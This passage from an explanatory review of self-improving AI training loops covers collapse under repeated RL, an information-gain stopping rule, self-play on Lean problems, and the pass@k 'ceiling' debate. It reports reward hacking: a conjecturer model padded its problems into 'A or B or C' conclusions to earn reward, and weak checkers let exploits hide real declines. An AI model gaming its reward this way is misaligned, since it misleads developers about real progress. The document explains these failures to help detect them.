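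| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

Early stopping recovered 10.4 points, about 40% of what the plain REINFORCE chains had lost from their peaks, which averaged 37.8%. The true share may be larger, because the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the peak. Early stopping limited the damage, but the resulting model was no better than the untrained one, which scored 25.0%.

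GRPO mainly helped by carrying more of each campaign's gain into the next. Within a campaign, accuracy still fell by 16.5 points on average from its peak, compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE. When Lin added early stopping to GRPO, two of three chains improved by about 3 points. The third was at about 33% after nine campaigns, then collapsed to zero in the tenth.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse either. Over three longer campaigns, a run with the penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and a run without it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. According to Lin, the penalty tied each campaign to the damaged model it started from.

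The exact size of the losses is uncertain because results differed between two sets of Python problems of matched difficulty. On the first set, a model trained with plain REINFORCE scored 12.3% after five campaigns, while an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7%. On the second, the trained model scored 41.5% and the untrained one 34.2%.

### Measuring what a new round adds

Lin's rule needs an accuracy measurement at every step. Wang and colleagues instead look for a warning in the training text itself. After each round, they fit a small language model of 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

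$$C_t=\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_t)-\bar\ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar\ell_{t-1}$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model fitted to round $t-1$. They call $C_t$ the *learnable information gain*. If the small model fits perfectly, it equals

$$C_t=D_{\text{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy. Suppose one round contains two types of problem equally often and the next contains only one of them. The KL term is +0.69 and the entropy change is −0.69, so the gain is zero. The data has changed, but nothing in it is new.

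In the 15-round R-Zero run described earlier, $C_t$ reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked at 43.0%. By the last round, accuracy was 28.9%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem had dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of text diversity did not clearly predict this decline. Across six self-improvement methods on the same starting model, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, versus 39.0% without the rule. Choosing each run's best checkpoint on the test set would have added only 0.8 points.

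The measure detects repetition but can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense. Random text would also be hard for the small model to predict, so a loop that produces stranger problems every round could look healthy.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed a loop that drifted in this way. They started with 3,323 mathematics problems stated in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the problems. For each problem the solver had not yet proved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler related one. Lean checked all the proofs.

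When the conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the conjecturer learned to hack it. More than 80% of its problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. These problems were solvable and suitably difficult but did little to help the solver with its targets.

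The remedy is a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the target and its clarity. The conjecturer's reward becomes

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. A problem solved in two of eight attempts gets 0.75. Multiplying this by a guide score of 0.9 gives 0.68, while multiplying it by a score of 0.2 gives 0.15.

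With the guide, the problems kept roughly the length and form of the originals. A curve fitted to the full method levels off at 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the guide, a small difference given that such fits vary by about 1.1 points. Asking for problems related to specific targets mattered more. With both that instruction and the guide removed, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose fitted limit was about 7% below that of the full method. A conjecturer that never learned helped less than a trained one, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

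The loop also depended on the solver's entropy. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, its entropy collapsed, and it solved almost every problem on either all of its attempts or none. The conjecturer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning too.

Chen and colleagues trace the typical failures of self-improvement to weak checking signals. This loop used Lean, the strongest kind of checker available, and still drifted. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the problem was worth solving. The guide still relied on human judgement of a problem's worth, because Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws.

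### Reliability and ability

Even a stable loop may only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish this from an ability to solve new problems with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

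Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes one much easier for the model but removes a rare success on the other:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate with one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

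Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with checkers had higher pass@$k$ at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. They conclude that the starting model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation could exceed that limit, as a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its starting model at every $k$ tested.

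The starting models' successes do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

Whether the ceiling matters depends partly on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. The starting model could already produce each step, but it produced the full solution too rarely for anyone to obtain it by sampling.

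### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, strengthened the case that the gains come from ability the model already has. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. These figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers.

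Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement from training on them must come from elsewhere. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found a similar gain for the Qwen model, but little benefit or even harm for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It argues that the Qwen model had probably seen the test problems before, and notes that the model's initial score was probably too low because the test prompt didn't suit it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards activate memorised answers.

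*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests clipping as the explanation, because it can change the policy's entropy even when the reward is random, and doubts that its own training data overlapped with Qwen's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, in which some random updates reinforce useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct.

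Random rewards don't help every model, so they can't explain all the gains from checkers. But because they do help Qwen2.5-Math, gains there are weak evidence that any particular reward works. For example, without a random-reward run for comparison, it is unclear how much the majority vote contributed to TTRL's gain on that model.

### Replies to the ceiling claim

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested whether a model improves just by favouring responses to which it already assigns high probability. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding either correct answers or responses that were likely under the starting model. With the probability reward, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 58.3% to 63.5% on MATH-500 and then fell to 19.6%. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so the policy had learned to write very short answers. With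 the correctness reward, accuracy was stable at 66.9%.

On that fairly easy test, beam search, which looks for likely responses without any training, scored even higher, at 69.2%. On harder competition problems, the correctness reward gave the 4-billion-parameter model higher accuracy than every form of sharpening and raised its pass@k. This is good evidence that correctness rewards do more than increase confidence. It is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, who argue that training selects correct solutions from those the model can already produce, because that selection also requires a correctness reward.

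In some studies, training has raised pass@k itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, so the new ability may have come from the teacher, as in distillation. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead up to $k=16$, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out the crossovers that Yue and colleagues saw at larger $k$.

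Bailey and colleagues looked at the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Self-play solved almost 10% of them after generating 8 million proofs. The baseline scores zero on this set by definition, because the set contains only problems it failed to solve, and it had generated only half as many proofs. Self-play's steady progress still suggests that intermediate problems can help a model solve harder ones, but there is no test of how many of the 1,346 the starting model would solve with the same number of attempts.

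Longer training might also get a model past the ceiling, but Yue and colleagues left that question open. Reflection AI reports that Beam's scores kept improving with more reinforcement learning, "with no sign of a plateau". This shows that the training was still useful after 100 million rollouts, but not that Beam had passed a ceiling. Yue and colleagues found gaps of more than 40 points between their trained models' pass@1 and the starting model's pass@256, so a model's accuracy could rise for a long time before it reached its starting model's pass@k.

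### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

In 2026, AI systems proved several mathematical results that had been open for decades despite people's attempts to prove them. The 2025 ceiling, measured on small open models with at most about a thousand attempts per problem, therefore does not establish a limit on what AI can discover.

It is hard to tell from the proofs how much a training loop contributed, because a system that solves an open problem may combine a larger pretrained model, reinforcement learning, long searches with many agents, proof checkers and ideas from human mathematicians. To measure the loop's contribution, a developer would have to run the same search, with the same compute and tools, using the model as it was before the loop. NVIDIA's olympiad recipe included a small comparison of this kind, but its reinforcement learning used human-made problems, so the comparison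 doesn't measure what a model gains from generating its own.

### Testing whether a loop is still learning

A rising training reward is not enough to show that a model is still learning, because the model may be repeating what it knows or exploiting the checker. Developers can test for continued learning in several ways, each of which compares the current model with the starting one.

The test problems should be newer than the pretraining data and unrelated to anything the loop has generated, so that memorised answers can't raise the score. A control run with random rewards shows how much of the gain occurs without any information about correctness. Testing a second model family also helps, since Qwen and Llama responded very differently. The skill being trained should have its own score, because in the leak experiment its collapse didn't show up in a broader average.

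*Pass@k at large k.* If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, the model is becoming more reliable on fewer problems. Both models need the same prompts and length limits. With $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are correct, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

so $n$ has to be at least $k$. On 200 problems, pass@256 takes at least 51,200 attempts per model. Someone also has to read a sample of the rare successes in mathematics, where a wrong argument can reach the right number.

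*Diversity of the generated problems.* Measuring learnable information gain can show when new rounds repeat old ones, and counting topics, near-duplicates and statement lengths can show a drift like the one Bailey and colleagues saw. Varied problems may still not be useful, so a stronger test is to train one copy of the solver on the new problems and another on saved ones for the same number of steps, then compare the two copies on the targets.

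*Audits of accepted solutions.* *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) warns that a checker that accepts wrong solutions can hide a decline in real performance. Auditors should concentrate on recently solved problems, where a new exploit would appear first. Even if they find no faults in 100 randomly chosen solutions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. For problems in Lean, the audit should cover the statements, since Lean already checks the proofs.

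*Skills outside the target domain.* Tests of other programming languages, instruction following and ordinary conversation can show whether the loop is damaging abilities it doesn't train. The starting score has to leave room for change. Lin tested programming prompts in languages other than English, but every model scored about 0%, so the test could not have detected a loss. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement outside the training domain comes from answer format. A grader that accepts the same answer in any reasonable format would prevent a model from gaining points just by learning where to write the answer.
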